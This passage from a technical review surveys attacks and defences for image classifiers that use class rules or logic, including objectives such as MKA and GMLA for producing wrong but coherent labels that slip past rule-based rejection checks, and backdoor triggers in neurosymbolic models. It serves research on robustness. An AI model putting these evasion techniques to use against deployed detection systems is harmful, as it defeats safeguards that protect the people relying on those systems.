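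For each possible answer, KEMLP adds the weight of the main model if it agrees, plus the weight of every rule that the answer satisfies. The probability of an answer o is proportional to

exp(b + w_main·[o agrees with the main model] + Σ wₖ·[o satisfies rule k]),

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and b is a constant for that answer. Training chooses the weights that best predict the correct labels, given an assumed balance of clean and attacked inputs.

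Suppose an attack makes the main model, which has a weight of 2, label a speed-limit sign "stop". The octagon detector and a red-colour detector both find nothing, and their preventive rules have weights of 1.5 each. Ignoring b, "stop" scores 2 and breaks both rules, while "not stop" scores 3 because it satisfies both. The probability of "stop" is e²/(e² + e³), or 0.27, so KEMLP corrects the error. With the octagon rule alone, the scores would be 2 and 1.5, and KEMLP would still predict "stop", with a probability of 0.62.

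A theoretical result explains why many weak detectors can help. In its simplest case, the main model is always right on clean inputs and always wrong on attacked ones, and there are n auxiliary models of each type. A permissive model detects its cue with probability α when the sign is a stop sign and ε when it is not. A preventive model reports its cue missing with probability α when the sign is not a stop sign and ε when it is. KEMLP's average accuracy over clean and attacked inputs is then at least

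1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, this guarantees 39% for one model of each type and 92% for five. The proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true label, and an attack that fools several models at once would violate this assumption.

The experiments used 12 types of German road sign. The table gives percent accuracy under L∞ attacks, with budgets measured in steps of the 255-step brightness scale.

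| Budget | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 99.4 | 67.3 | 43.1 | 13.5 | 3.6 |
| KEMLP | 98.3 | 85.4 | 71.8 | 48.9 | 26.1 |

KEMLP raised accuracy against physical attacks on stop signs from 5% to 87.5%, with no loss on clean signs. The clean-sign and attacked-sign accuracies in that test are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it used only about 40 images of each kind. KEMLP also improved accuracy under simulated fog, snow and image compression, including for main models already trained on adversarial examples.

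The white-box attacks targeted only the main model, so they affected the octagon detector only through side effects. Gürel and colleagues also attacked substitutes that imitated the whole system, and they report gains there too. But an attacker with full access to every component could try to fool the main model and the octagon detector together. The table therefore shows how well the auxiliary models compensate for a fooled main model, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard it is to fool all the models.

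### Correcting wrong attributes

In a neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), the class depends entirely on recognised attributes. A neural network estimates the probability of each possible colour, shape and so on. A probabilistic circuit, which is a model of how attributes and classes occur together, gives the probability of each class for any set of attributes. NPC multiplies the two and adds up the results:

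P(y | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) · P(y | a),

where x is the image, y is a class, and the sum runs over every possible set of attributes a.

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, point out that if an attack turns "red, circle, slash" into "blue, circle, slash", most of the probability moves to a combination that may match no real sign. The circuit then has little basis for linking that combination to the no-entry sign, even though two of the three attributes are still right.

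Their robust version, RNPC, treats such a combination as a misspelling of a known one. The Hamming distance between two sets of attributes is the number of attributes on which they differ. Let d_min be the smallest distance between common attribute sets that belong to different classes. RNPC then gives each class a neighbourhood that contains its own common sets and any uncommon set within distance

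r = ⌊(d_min − 1)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. No set can belong to two neighbourhoods. If it were within r of two classes, those classes would be at most 2r apart, which is less than d_min. Up to r wrong attributes therefore leave the set in the neighbourhood of the correct class.

For example, suppose there are only two signs, "red, circle, slash" and "blue, square, arrow". They differ in all three attributes, so d_min is 3 and r is 1. An attack on the first sign lowers the probability of red to 0.1, while circle and slash stay at 0.95 each. The exact set "red, circle, slash" now has a probability of 0.09, and "blue, circle, slash" has 0.81. The first sign's neighbourhood, which includes every set with at most one wrong attribute, has a total probability of 0.91, so RNPC still picks the right sign. If the circuit gave "blue, circle, slash" a 30% chance of being the first sign,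 NPC would pick the wrong sign. If the attack also changed the shape, "blue, square, slash" would be closer to the second sign, and RNPC would fail too.

RNPC needs classes that differ in several attributes. When d_min is 1 or 2, r is zero and RNPC cannot tolerate any errors. In the cat-and-motorbike example, r would be zero because the permitted label sets "animal" and "cat, animal" differ in one label. Two speed-limit signs that differ only in the number have the same problem. Chen and Zhao restricted the attribute combinations in their datasets so that d_min was between 3 and 5.

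In one of the datasets, each image shows five handwritten digits, and the task is to add them up. Any two permitted combinations differ in at least five digits, so r is 2. NPC and RNPC both had accuracy above 99% on clean images. Under an L∞ attack on one digit with a budget of 0.11, NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. RNPC's advantage was larger when the attack targeted at most r digits, and it tended to shrink beyond that.

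On synthetic faces, RNPC did about as well as NPC. On road signs, both lost much of their advantage over other attribute-based models as the attack budget grew, because an attack on one attribute also changed others. Diamond-shaped signs in that dataset are always white, so the network may use the shape to recognise the colour. Melacci and colleagues found a similar problem in pairing, where the scores for related classes move together. When r is 1, two linked errors are too many. Training on adversarial examples reduced the spread of errors between attributes and made both NPC and RNPC more robust.

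### Robustness depends on the attribute recogniser

Chen and Zhao also prove a limit on how far an attack can move NPC's class probabilities. They measure the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For the classes, this distance is at most the distance for the full sets of attributes. This is because the circuit uses the same class probabilities for any given set of attributes before and after the attack, and averaging with fixed probabilities cannot move two distributions further apart. If the attributes are independent given the image, the distance for the full sets is at most the sum of the distances for the individual attributes.

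The limit therefore depends only on the attribute recogniser, and the circuit adds no weakness of its own. RNPC has a similar limit, which depends on how much each neighbourhood's probability changes. Neither result makes the recogniser robust. If an attack cuts the probability of red from 0.95 to 0.1, the limit for NPC is at least 0.85, which allows almost any change in the predicted class.

A stable prediction can also be wrong. When the team set r to 5 on the five-digit task, every neighbourhood contained every combination, so the image no longer affected the answer. Accuracy was 29.9% on both clean and attacked images.

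### When fixed logic helps

NPC learns its circuit from data, but other systems pass the recognised attributes to a hand-written program. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this makes models more robust. It compares systems built with Scallop, a logic programming language that allows training through the program, with ordinary networks that have the same image or sound recogniser. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success, the share of clean accuracy that the attack removed. Ranges cover different Scallop settings.

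| Task | Accuracy, network | Accuracy, with logic | Attack success, network | Attack success, with logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add three digits | 97.5% | 97.8% | 18% | 7% |
| Add five digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99% | 10–11% |
| Count the 3s and 4s in five digits | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31% | 7–9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97% | 94–97% |
| Leaf species | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60% | 68–79% |
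| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66% | 81–87% |
| Pathfinder (connected dots) | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71% | 97–99% |

The gap was largest on adding five digits, but that result is hard to interpret because the ordinary network had barely learned the task. The counting task is a fairer comparison, since both models were accurate, and logic still cut attack success from 31% to less than 10%. The program accepts every combination of digits in these tasks, so it probably helps by replacing a learned calculation, which an attacker could exploit, with one that is always correct.

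The logic made almost no difference on photographs, and the attacks did more damage on leaves, speech and connected dots. In Pathfinder, the network is supposed to mark the dots and the path between them as input to the program. Richards and colleagues found that it instead switched one dot on or off to signal its answer, regardless of where the real dots were. The program's reasoning was valid, but its input did not describe the picture. This kind of shortcut can also satisfy a constraint loss without the model learning what the classes mean.

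In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (September 2026) studied backdoor attacks, which tamper with a model's training, whereas adversarial examples alter the input to a finished model. The attacker usually adds a pattern called a trigger to some training images and changes their labels. The model then behaves normally until an image contains the trigger. The study compared ordinary networks with DeepProbLog, which feeds recognised concepts into a logic program, on four tasks. The attacker could alter images and labels but not the program.

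DeepProbLog was more robust on average, but the benefit depended on the attacker's goal. Suppose a program adds 7 to the digit in an image. The answer must lie between 7 and 16, so no trigger in the image can make the program output 3. An attacker who wants 12 only has to make the network read the digit as 5. Corallo and colleagues use the term "reachability" for whether the program can output a given target. Logic gave substantial protection against some targeted attacks, but little against attackers who would accept any wrong answer, because almost every misread digit gives a wrong sum that the program permits.

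The same reasoning applies to adversarial examples when the attacker can influence a fixed program only through the recognised concepts. No attack, however strong, can produce an outcome that the program rules out, but preventing wrong outcomes that the program permits depends on the recogniser.

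## Attacks that add the class rules to their objective

An attacker can also use the defender's constraint loss, φ. Because φ is differentiable, an attacker who knows the class rules and has the model can compute how each pixel affects it, then search for an image whose predicted labels are wrong but still satisfy the rules. Melacci and colleagues designed the full version of MKA to do this, as a test of their own defence.

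### The objective

MKA solves

minimise max(l_p(x′), −κ) − min(l_n(x′), κ) + αφ(x′) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here l_p is the logit of the true label with the lowest score, and l_n is the logit of the false label with the highest score. The pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Each part of the objective has its own job:

- max(l_p, −κ) rewards the attack for lowering the true label's logit, until it reaches −κ.
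- −min(l_n, κ) rewards it for raising the false label's logit, until it reaches κ.
- αφ penalises predictions that break the class rules, and α sets how much this matters.

With κ = 2, the rewards stop once the true label's score falls to 0.12 and the false label's score rises to 0.88, both well past the usual cut-off of 0.5.

The attack starts with the labels nearest to flipping because these are usually the easiest to change. Once a logit passes its limit, the attack moves on to the next label of the same kind, so it can flip several labels in turn. Melacci and colleagues found that this worked better than attacking all the labels at once.

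Setting α to 0 gives the version without rules, which they used for their black-box tests. In those tests they also removed the cap κ, so the attack kept increasing the model's confidence in the error. The cap matters more when α is above 0, because without it the attack could make up for a broken rule by pushing the two logits further apart.

If α is too small, the rules don't affect the attack, but if it is too large, the attack may leave the correct labels in place, since these usually satisfy the rules already. Melacci and colleagues used 0.1 on ANIMALS and 1 on PASCAL-Part. The rule weights on ANIMALS add up to 27, so αφ can't exceed 2.7 there, while the logit part can fall as low as −4.

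### What the rule term permits

The cat-and-motorbike rules show what kind of error this objective favours. The table follows a photograph of a cat through a possible attack.

| Stage | Cat | Animal | Motorbike | Vehicle | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Two labels flipped | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All four labels flipped | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

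The weakest true label is "cat" and the strongest false label is "vehicle", so the attack flips these first. The model now predicts "animal" and "vehicle" together, which breaks a rule and raises φ to 0.86. Lowering the animal score removes most of that penalty. In the last row, every label is wrong, but the answer "motorbike and vehicle" is coherent. The four rules contribute 0.045, 0.072, 0.092 and 0.007 to φ, which total about 0.22.

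The remaining 0.22 comes from scores that are not quite 0 or 1. If the attack pushed them to 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99, φ would fall to 0.03, lower than for the original photograph. No threshold on φ could then reject the altered image while accepting the original.

The φ term constrains only the predictions, and only the valid pixel range and the budget ε limit the pixels. Any two images that produce the same four scores have the same φ, even if one is a photograph and the other is noise. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, holding four scores fixed still leaves at least 3,068 independent directions for a small change. MKA can therefore make a wrong answer coherent, but the φ term does not by itself keep the image on the data distribution.

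### How the rules steer the search

In the experiments, the logit part of MKA targeted only the main classes, so the other labels could change only as a side effect or through φ. Melacci and colleagues gave the attacker the rule that the main classes are mutually exclusive on ANIMALS and CIFAR-100, so even the version without the φ term used one of the rules.

The φ term let the attack succeed on the albatross photograph that the system had rejected in the black-box example. The constraint loss again rose as the label changed to "ostrich", but then fell below the threshold, and the system accepted the image. The change to the photograph was essentially invisible.

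The attack needs few extra changes to satisfy the rules in this case. A bird that is a good flier must be an albatross, so the attacker has to lower the "good flier" score as well. No rule requires an ostrich to have long legs or a long neck, so those scores can stay as they are.

However, the φ term is not a very efficient guide, because it mostly pushes the attack back towards the correct answer. Suppose "bird" and "good flier" both score 0.999 and the attack has lowered "albatross" to 0.12. The penalty for the broken rule is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.88, or about 0.88. The sigmoid is almost flat at 0.999, so lowering the logit for "good flier" reduces the penalty at a rate of only 0.0009. Raising the logit for "albatross", which undoes the attack's progress, reduces it at a rate of 0.105, about 120 times as fast.

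Melacci and colleagues used logits in one part of the objective to avoid this problem, since logits do not pass through the sigmoid. An attacker who knows the rules could also lower the "good flier" logit directly, so MKA may miss coherent errors that a better-designed attack would find.

### Results with full access

The table gives the percentage of images handled correctly when the attacker has full access to the model. The scoring and budgets are the same as in the black-box tests. APGD-CE is the AutoAttack method that does not use the class rules.

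| Model and defence | ANIMALS, MKA | ANIMALS, APGD-CE | CIFAR-100, MKA | CIFAR-100, APGD-CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no defence | 25.6 | 21.9 | 29.0 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuned, training with rules | 31.7 | 51.1 | 31.4 | 29.6 |
| Fine-tuned, rejection | 39.3 | 36.8 | 31.1 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuned, both | 60.7 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuned, Neural Rejection | 37.3 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 35.3 |
| Last layer only, rejection | 49.8 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 33.2 |
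| Last layer only, both | 56.8 | 47.8 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Last layer only, both, larger λ | 57.5 | 45.8 | 30.8 | 34.0 |
| Last layer only, Neural Rejection | 55.5 | 58.5 | 30.5 | 30.1 |

On ANIMALS under MKA, training with the rules raised the fine-tuned model's score from 25.6% to 31.7%, and adding rejection raised it to 60.7%. Neural Rejection reached 37.3%.

Training with rules alone gained 6.1 points and rejection alone gained 13.7, but together they gained 35.1. The rejection threshold probably explains much of the extra gain. Training with rules lowers φ on ordinary images, so a threshold that rejects about 10% of them is lower too, and an attacker has to satisfy the rules more closely to avoid rejection.

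The gains on CIFAR-100 were much smaller. The fine-tuned model scored 29.0% without a defence, 31.4% after training with rules, and 37.6% with both rule training and rejection. Neural Rejection scored nearly as high, at 36.5%.

The number and quality of the rules also mattered less when the attacker knew them. Melacci and colleagues repeated the white-box test on ANIMALS with the shortened and faulty rule lists. The length of the list had no clear effect on the results, and MKA did about as much damage with faulty rules as with correct ones.

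### Does the attacker need a larger change?

Melacci and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the rules can get past the defence, but only with a larger change to the image. On ANIMALS, the same loss of accuracy required larger changes for models trained with rules than for the others. On CIFAR-100, this was true only for small budgets. With a large enough budget, MKA always evaded the rejection test.

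Part of this conclusion follows from the definition of the task. To beat a given model with rejection, an altered image must be misclassified and also have a low φ. Any image that meets both conditions would also beat the model without rejection, so adding rejection can't make the smallest successful change smaller. The experiments are needed to measure how much larger it becomes.

An attack gives only an upper limit on that distance, because it may miss a smaller change that would have worked. A high score under MKA could mean that few coherent errors exist within the budget, or that MKA is bad at finding them.

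The APGD-CE results suggest that MKA misses many adversarial examples. On ANIMALS, APGD-CE did more damage than MKA to four of the five models that used rule-based rejection, even though its objective did not include the rules. It lowered the score of the last-layer model with both defences to 47.8%, compared with 56.8% under MKA. On CIFAR-100, MKA did more damage to all five models, though the difference was only 0.2 points for the fine-tuned model with both defences.

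An attacker could also run both attacks on every image and keep whichever result worked. Against the fine-tuned ANIMALS model with both defences, MKA succeeded on 39.3% of the images and APGD-CE on 33.4%. The combined score, the share of images on which both attacks fail, would be between 27.3% if they never succeeded on the same image and 60.7% if their successes overlapped as much as possible. The published averages are not enough to determine where in that range it lies.

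### Why the stronger attacks were not strong enough

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces APGD, which is designed to fix a common weakness in attacks with a fixed step size. APGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. Each step also keeps some of the direction of the previous one.

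Tests with AutoAttack, which includes two versions of APGD, showed that weak attacks had made many defences look more robust than they were. The tests covered more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. All but two classifiers had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of them the difference was more than ten percentage points.

The choice of loss can matter as much as the step size. APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, which for a single-label classifier is −log of the probability of the true class. When the model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack cannot use it to choose how to change the input. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 model by dividing all its logits by a constant, which made the attack much more effective without changing any of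 the model's decisions.

The same problem may explain the one rejecting model on ANIMALS that did better under APGD-CE than under MKA. Without rejection, that model, which was fine-tuned and trained with the rules, still scored 51.1% under APGD-CE but only 18.0% under APGD-T, which uses a different loss. The 51.1% is therefore much too high as a measure of its robustness. Training with φ favours decisive scores, which would make the cross-entropy gradient smaller. If so, the 66.6% for the same model with rejection is probably too high as well.

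APGD-T has a different drawback. Its loss is a ratio of differences between logits, so doubling every logit leaves it unchanged, and the attack gains nothing from making the model more confident in an error. Output scores near the middle raise φ, which may be why rejection lifted that model's score under APGD-T from 18.0% to 97.3%. A defender who had tested only with APGD-T would have greatly overestimated the system's robustness.

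None of the reported attacks combined the adaptive steps of APGD with logit-based targets and the φ term. It is hard to predict how much stronger such an attack would be. With the same cross-entropy loss, APGD reduced the average accuracy of 43 ordinary classifiers to 54.00%, only slightly below the 54.84% reached by the best fixed-step method. But defences that reject inputs may be harder to optimise against. In Sotgiu's comparison, an attack that searches for a good step size did more damage than a standard attack to Neural Rejection on handwritten digits, and to a multi-layer version of it on both digits and CIFAR-10.

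I would therefore treat the white-box scores as upper limits on robustness. I expect a well-designed attack to lower the 60.7%, though perhaps not all the way to the undefended 25.6%.

### How secret can the rules be?

Melacci and colleagues reply that attackers often will not have the rules, and that building practical black-box attacks that can infer them remains an open challenge. Sotgiu similarly concludes in a thesis that such defences work best when the attacker does not know about the detector.

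The scores fall a lot when the attacker has full access. For the fine-tuned ANIMALS model with both defences, the score under MKA was 98.3% in the black-box test and 60.7% in the white-box test. The white-box attacker had both the model and the rules, so the drop does not measure the value of keeping the rules secret. Measuring that would require a white-box attack on the same model with α set to 0, which the published tables do not include. The closest substitute is APGD-CE, and its success against four of the five models shows that an attacker with access to the model can do a lot of damage without the rules.

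An attacker could also have obtained the rules in these experiments easily. The ANIMALS rules were already in a textbook, and anyone could guess that a trout is a fish or that a handlebar belongs to a bicycle or motorbike. An attacker with labelled data could learn the rules from it, as the sequential model of Buleshnyi and colleagues largely did.

An attacker may not need to know the rules. A rule that is true of every real animal is true of every real ostrich, so an attacker who gives the albatross photograph all the labels of a real ostrich will satisfy every correct rule, including the secret ones. This may take a larger change than MKA needs, because it alters labels that no rule mentions. The attacker must also know which labels the system uses, so hiding some of the classes would help the defender more than hiding the rules. But the hidden scores come from the same network features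 as the visible ones, so an attacker with access to the network could try to match the features of a real ostrich, which would make the hidden scores match too.

Some details are harder to guess, such as the weight of each rule and the exact threshold. An attacker can allow for this by aiming for a φ well below any likely threshold, but this makes the search harder.

Security researchers usually don't rely on this kind of secrecy. *SoK* (2026), a study of colluding attackers in machine-learning pipelines, assumes by default that the attacker knows the defence, and calls attackers who don't "naïve". *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) likewise gives the attacker the classifier and the constraints, although its constraints apply to input features rather than labels. By this standard, the white-box results are the main test of the rule-based defence, and the black-box results show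 what protection it adds against less informed attackers.

### Searching for broken rules

MKA looks for errors that satisfy the class rules, whereas *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes looking for small changes that break them. The paper's concept-based property attack (ConPAtt) is meant to find faults in a model so that its developers can fix them.

A typical property is "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign". "Stop sign" is one of the network's outputs, while "red" and "octagonal" are concepts it may have learned internally. To detect these concepts, the developer attaches a small linear classifier to a hidden layer and trains it on labelled examples, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. A property can combine several if–then statements, and breaking any one of them breaks the whole property.

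ConPAtt starts from an input x that satisfies the property and searches for the smallest change δ such that x + δ violates it. A t-norm turns the property into a differentiable truth value, as in the constraint loss, so an existing attack can lower that value instead of the score for one class.

Adding the class rules to the objective can expose faults that an ordinary attack would ignore. One such rule is "if a sign is not octagonal, it is not a stop sign". An altered image could break this rule if the network still predicts "stop sign" but no longer recognises the octagon. This would be a failure for an ordinary attack, because the final label is still right, but a success for ConPAtt.

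Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that ordinary attacks are a special case of ConPAtt in which the "if" part is always true. They also prove that adding concepts to the "if" part can't enlarge the set of outputs that count as a success. For example, an attack breaks the stop-sign property only if it makes the network predict "red" and "octagonal" but not "stop sign". Any such output also counts as a success for an ordinary attack on "stop sign", which only requires that label to be missing. Of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no outputs, four count as a success for the ordinary attack and one for ConPAtt.

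The theorem's reduction applies only to combinations of concepts and final labels. If only the final label counts, both attacks accept the same answer, "not a stop sign". A smaller set of acceptable outputs also doesn't make one easier to reach, and the smallest successful change can't get smaller. Dankworth and Schwalbe instead hope to gain speed by searching backwards through the network. Each linear concept classifier divides a hidden layer into two halves, so the search could discard the half where the concept is absent.

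The 2025 paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. The planned tests use handwritten digits, German road signs and ImageNet. Mistakes by the added concept classifiers will complicate these tests. Dankworth and Schwalbe think it is probably easier to fool these classifiers than to break the network's logic, so a violated property may be due to a weak octagon detector rather than a fault in how the network recognises stop signs.

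ConPAtt would not find the coherent errors that MKA looks for, because the property still holds if an attack makes the network miss the red colour, the octagon and the stop sign at once. Retraining on ConPAtt's examples could also weaken the rejection test. Dankworth and Schwalbe want the network to obey the rules on altered images too, which would leave fewer contradictions to detect. Melacci and colleagues suggest using adversarial training to do the opposite, making the network break the rules more strongly away from the real data.

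## Attacks that use a label hierarchy to choose what must change

An attacker who wants wrong but coherent labels can decide which ones to change before altering any pixels. MKA chooses them during its search, which penalises broken rules. The generalized multi-label attack (GMLA), which Mahmood and Elhamifar published in 2024, instead chooses them beforehand using a label hierarchy, a tree in which broad classes such as "vehicle" sit above narrower ones such as "car". They designed GMLA to address faults in two simpler attacks.

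### Two simple attacks and their contradictions

Both attacks follow the framework of Song and colleagues, with its set A of labels to flip and set B of labels to preserve. Let Ω be the attacker's target labels, and let L(x′, S) be the model's loss on the labels in a set S. The attack called MLA-U flips the targets and ignores everything else:

maximise L(x + e, Ω) over e, subject to ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε.

MLA-C also tries to hold all the other labels, Ω̄, where they are:

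maximise L(x + e, Ω) − L(x + e, Ω̄) over e, subject to ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε.

Either attack can leave a contradiction. In one photograph where the target was "boat", MLA-U removed "boat" and "craft" but left "vehicle". MLA-C removed only "boat", so the model still predicted a craft and a vehicle but no particular kind of either. In a street scene, a simple attack removed "vehicle" but left "car" and "motorcycle".

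MLA-C met its objective, but when the label list includes broader classes, meeting that objective can leave a parent class without a child. This problem could not arise for Song and colleagues, who used the 20 original PASCAL VOC labels, which include no parent classes. One of their attacks removed "person" from 93 of 100 photographs while changing only 0.3% of the other labels.

The gradients of the two terms in MLA-C's objective can also conflict. A network may recognise "bicycle" and "vehicle" partly from the same wheels, so a change that hides the bicycle tends to weaken "vehicle" too. The first term rewards that change and the second penalises it. Mahmood and Elhamifar measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients on OpenImages, a photograph collection with 9,600 labels. Most values were −0.8 or lower, where −1 means that the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.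 The researchers suspect that the model has learned spurious links between labels. More labels make the conflict worse because the second term sums more losses, which makes its gradient larger.

### Finding the labels that must change together

GMLA first expands the target set into a consistent target set, Ψ. This is the smallest set of labels that includes the targets and gives a coherent prediction when every label in the set is flipped. The table shows three cases for a tree with "vehicle" above "car" and "motorcycle".

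| Labels present | Target | Consistent target set | Labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle, car, motorcycle | vehicle | vehicle, car, motorcycle | none |
| vehicle, car, motorcycle | car | car | vehicle, motorcycle |
| vehicle, car | car | car, vehicle | none |

In the top row, removing the parent label means both child labels must be removed too. In the middle row, the attacker can remove "car" alone because "motorcycle" still implies "vehicle". In the bottom row, no other label implies "vehicle", so the attacker must remove it too.

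The search applies the same reasoning to trees of any depth. It moves down from the target, marking each present child for removal unless that child has another present parent. It also moves up from the target, marking each present parent unless that parent has another present child. The marked labels depend on the model's predictions, so removing the same target can require removing different labels in different photographs. In the tree for PASCAL VOC, if a boat is the only man-made object in a picture, removing "boat" also means removing "craft", "vehicle", "conveyance" and "instrumentality".

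Mahmood and Elhamifar give two formal conditions for a coherent prediction. A present parent must have at least one present child, and a parent whose children are all absent must be absent. These conditions are logically equivalent, and they permit "car" without its parent "vehicle". The paper's examples treat that combination as a contradiction, and the search avoids it by removing children along with their parent, but a coherence check based only on the written conditions would miss it.

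The search also covers only labels that the model already predicts, so it suits attacks that remove labels. It would not find that adding "car" to a picture of an empty field also requires adding "vehicle".

### Holding the other labels still

The second part of GMLA replaces the competing terms of MLA-C with a constraint:

maximise L(x + e, Ψ) over e, subject to L(x + e, Ψ̄) = L(x, Ψ̄) and ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε.

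Here Ψ̄ stands for all the labels outside Ψ. MLA-C rewards the attack for making the model more confident about those labels, whereas GMLA only requires their total loss to stay the same.

For a small change e, the loss on the other labels changes by about g·e, where g is its gradient. The constraint therefore becomes g·e = 0, which means that e must be at right angles to g. To get such a step, GMLA takes the sign of each entry in the target gradient, as an ordinary L∞ attack would, to form a vector ν. It then subtracts the part of ν that lies along g:

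ν − (ν·g/‖g‖²)g.

Finally, it rescales the result so that its largest entry has size ε.

If a three-pixel image has a target gradient of (2, −1, 1) and a gradient g = (1, 0, 1) for the other labels, the ordinary step is the sign vector ν = (1, −1, 1). It raises the target loss by 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, but also raises the loss on the other labels by 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Since ν·g and ‖g‖² are both 2, GMLA subtracts g from ν and moves along (0, −1, 0). This step raises the target loss by 1 and leaves the other loss unchanged.

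A better step under the same constraint is (1, −1, −1), which also leaves the other loss unchanged and raises the target loss by 2. The supplement to the 2024 paper describes the GMLA step as the closest projection of the sign vector, which need not be the most damaging step allowed. GMLA's results are therefore a lower limit on what such an attack could do.

The constraint applies only to the total loss, so "person" can become less certain if "dog" becomes more certain by the same amount. The constraint is also a linear approximation. GMLA recomputes the gradients as it goes and uses APGD's adaptive step sizes, but some unrelated labels still flip.

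GMLA projects only when the two aims conflict strongly. In the three-pixel example, the cosine between the two loss gradients is 3/√12, or 0.87. The attack tries to raise one loss without raising the other, so the cosine between its two aims is −0.87, just past the −0.85 cut-off for projecting used on OpenImages. In milder conflicts, GMLA scales both gradients to the same length and combines them, which prevents thousands of other labels from outweighing a few targets.

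### Results on PASCAL VOC and NUS-WIDE

Three measures describe the results:

- The naive fooling rate is the share of attacked images in which every target label changed.
- The semantic-based fooling rate is the share in which every target label changed and the prediction was also coherent under the tree.
- The non-target flip rate is the average share of labels outside the consistent target set that changed, counting only successful attacks.

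Mahmood and Elhamifar built the trees for two datasets using WordNet, a database of English words that records, for example, that a car is a kind of motor vehicle. PASCAL VOC gained 15 broader classes, for a total of 35 labels, and NUS-WIDE gained 36, for a total of 116. The researchers attacked three classifiers. ML-GCN explicitly learns how labels relate, partly from how often they occur together. ASL uses a loss that compensates for most labels being absent from most images. ML-Decoder uses attention to link labels to parts of the image.

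The table gives the naive and semantic-based fooling rates, in percent, for one target label. The budget was 0.01, or about two and a half steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

| Model and attack | PASCAL VOC, naive | PASCAL VOC, semantic | NUS-WIDE, naive | NUS-WIDE, semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, MLA-U | 100.0 | 75.5 | 99.7 | 43.5 |
| ML-GCN, MLA-C | 99.9 | 68.9 | 96.4 | 27.4 |
| ML-GCN, GMLA | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 95.8 |
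| ASL, MLA-U | 100.0 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| ASL, MLA-C | 100.0 | 39.7 | 100.0 | 35.5 |
| ASL, GMLA | 100.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| ML-Decoder, MLA-U | 99.7 | 66.2 | 98.8 | 56.4 |
| ML-Decoder, MLA-C | 99.1 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| ML-Decoder, GMLA | 99.1 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 84.9 |

GMLA changed the target about as often as MLA-U but produced far fewer contradictions. The gap remained with more targets. With three targets on NUS-WIDE, GMLA's semantic-based rate against ML-GCN was 87.8%, compared with 31.2% for MLA-U.

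The MLA-U rows show that a defender who relies on the tree can miss even attacks that don't use the hierarchy. Three-quarters of MLA-U's attacks on ML-GCN with PASCAL VOC would pass the check. Melacci and colleagues' "pairing" probably explains this, since a change that removes a narrow class often removes the broader class too.

For ML-GCN on PASCAL VOC, the non-target flip rate was 4.9% for MLA-U, 3.0% for MLA-C and 2.7% for GMLA. A fourth attack, based on linear programming, had a rate of 0.1%, but it changed the target in only 56.1% of images. The measure ignores failed attacks, so an attack that succeeds only on easy images can look very precise.

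GMLA's images also transferred best between models. For this test, Mahmood and Elhamifar scaled up the changes to a budget of 0.1, ten times the original, and used only images that had fooled the source model. The result shows that coherent errors can transfer to another classifier, but it doesn't show that they do when the changes are too small to notice.

### How much the coherence rates depend on the test

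An earlier version of the work, *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022), reported much lower coherence for the simple attacks. It used a budget of 0.004, about one brightness step, and checked each prediction both near the target label and across the whole tree. For ML-GCN on PASCAL VOC, 62.7% of MLA-U attacks succeeded and passed the local check, but only 28.1% succeeded and passed the global one. For MLA-C, the figure was 5.1% on both checks.

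The 5.1% fits the argument against MLA-C, because an attack that holds every other label fixed will usually leave a parent label without a child. The 68.9% in the 2024 paper must mean that MLA-C often failed to keep those parent labels fixed. The gap between the two figures has no single clear cause, because the papers used different budgets, chose their targets differently, and may not have checked the same amount of the tree.

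In 2022, the global check caught more MLA-U attacks on ML-GCN than on ASL, which Mahmood and Elhamifar attributed to ML-GCN's explicit modelling of label relationships. In the 2024 results for PASCAL VOC, however, MLA-U was more coherent on ML-GCN than on ASL, so it is unclear whether learning label relationships makes a classifier's errors easier or harder to spot. These experiments did not include the newer classifiers, described by Zhu and colleagues, that work out label correlations separately for each image.

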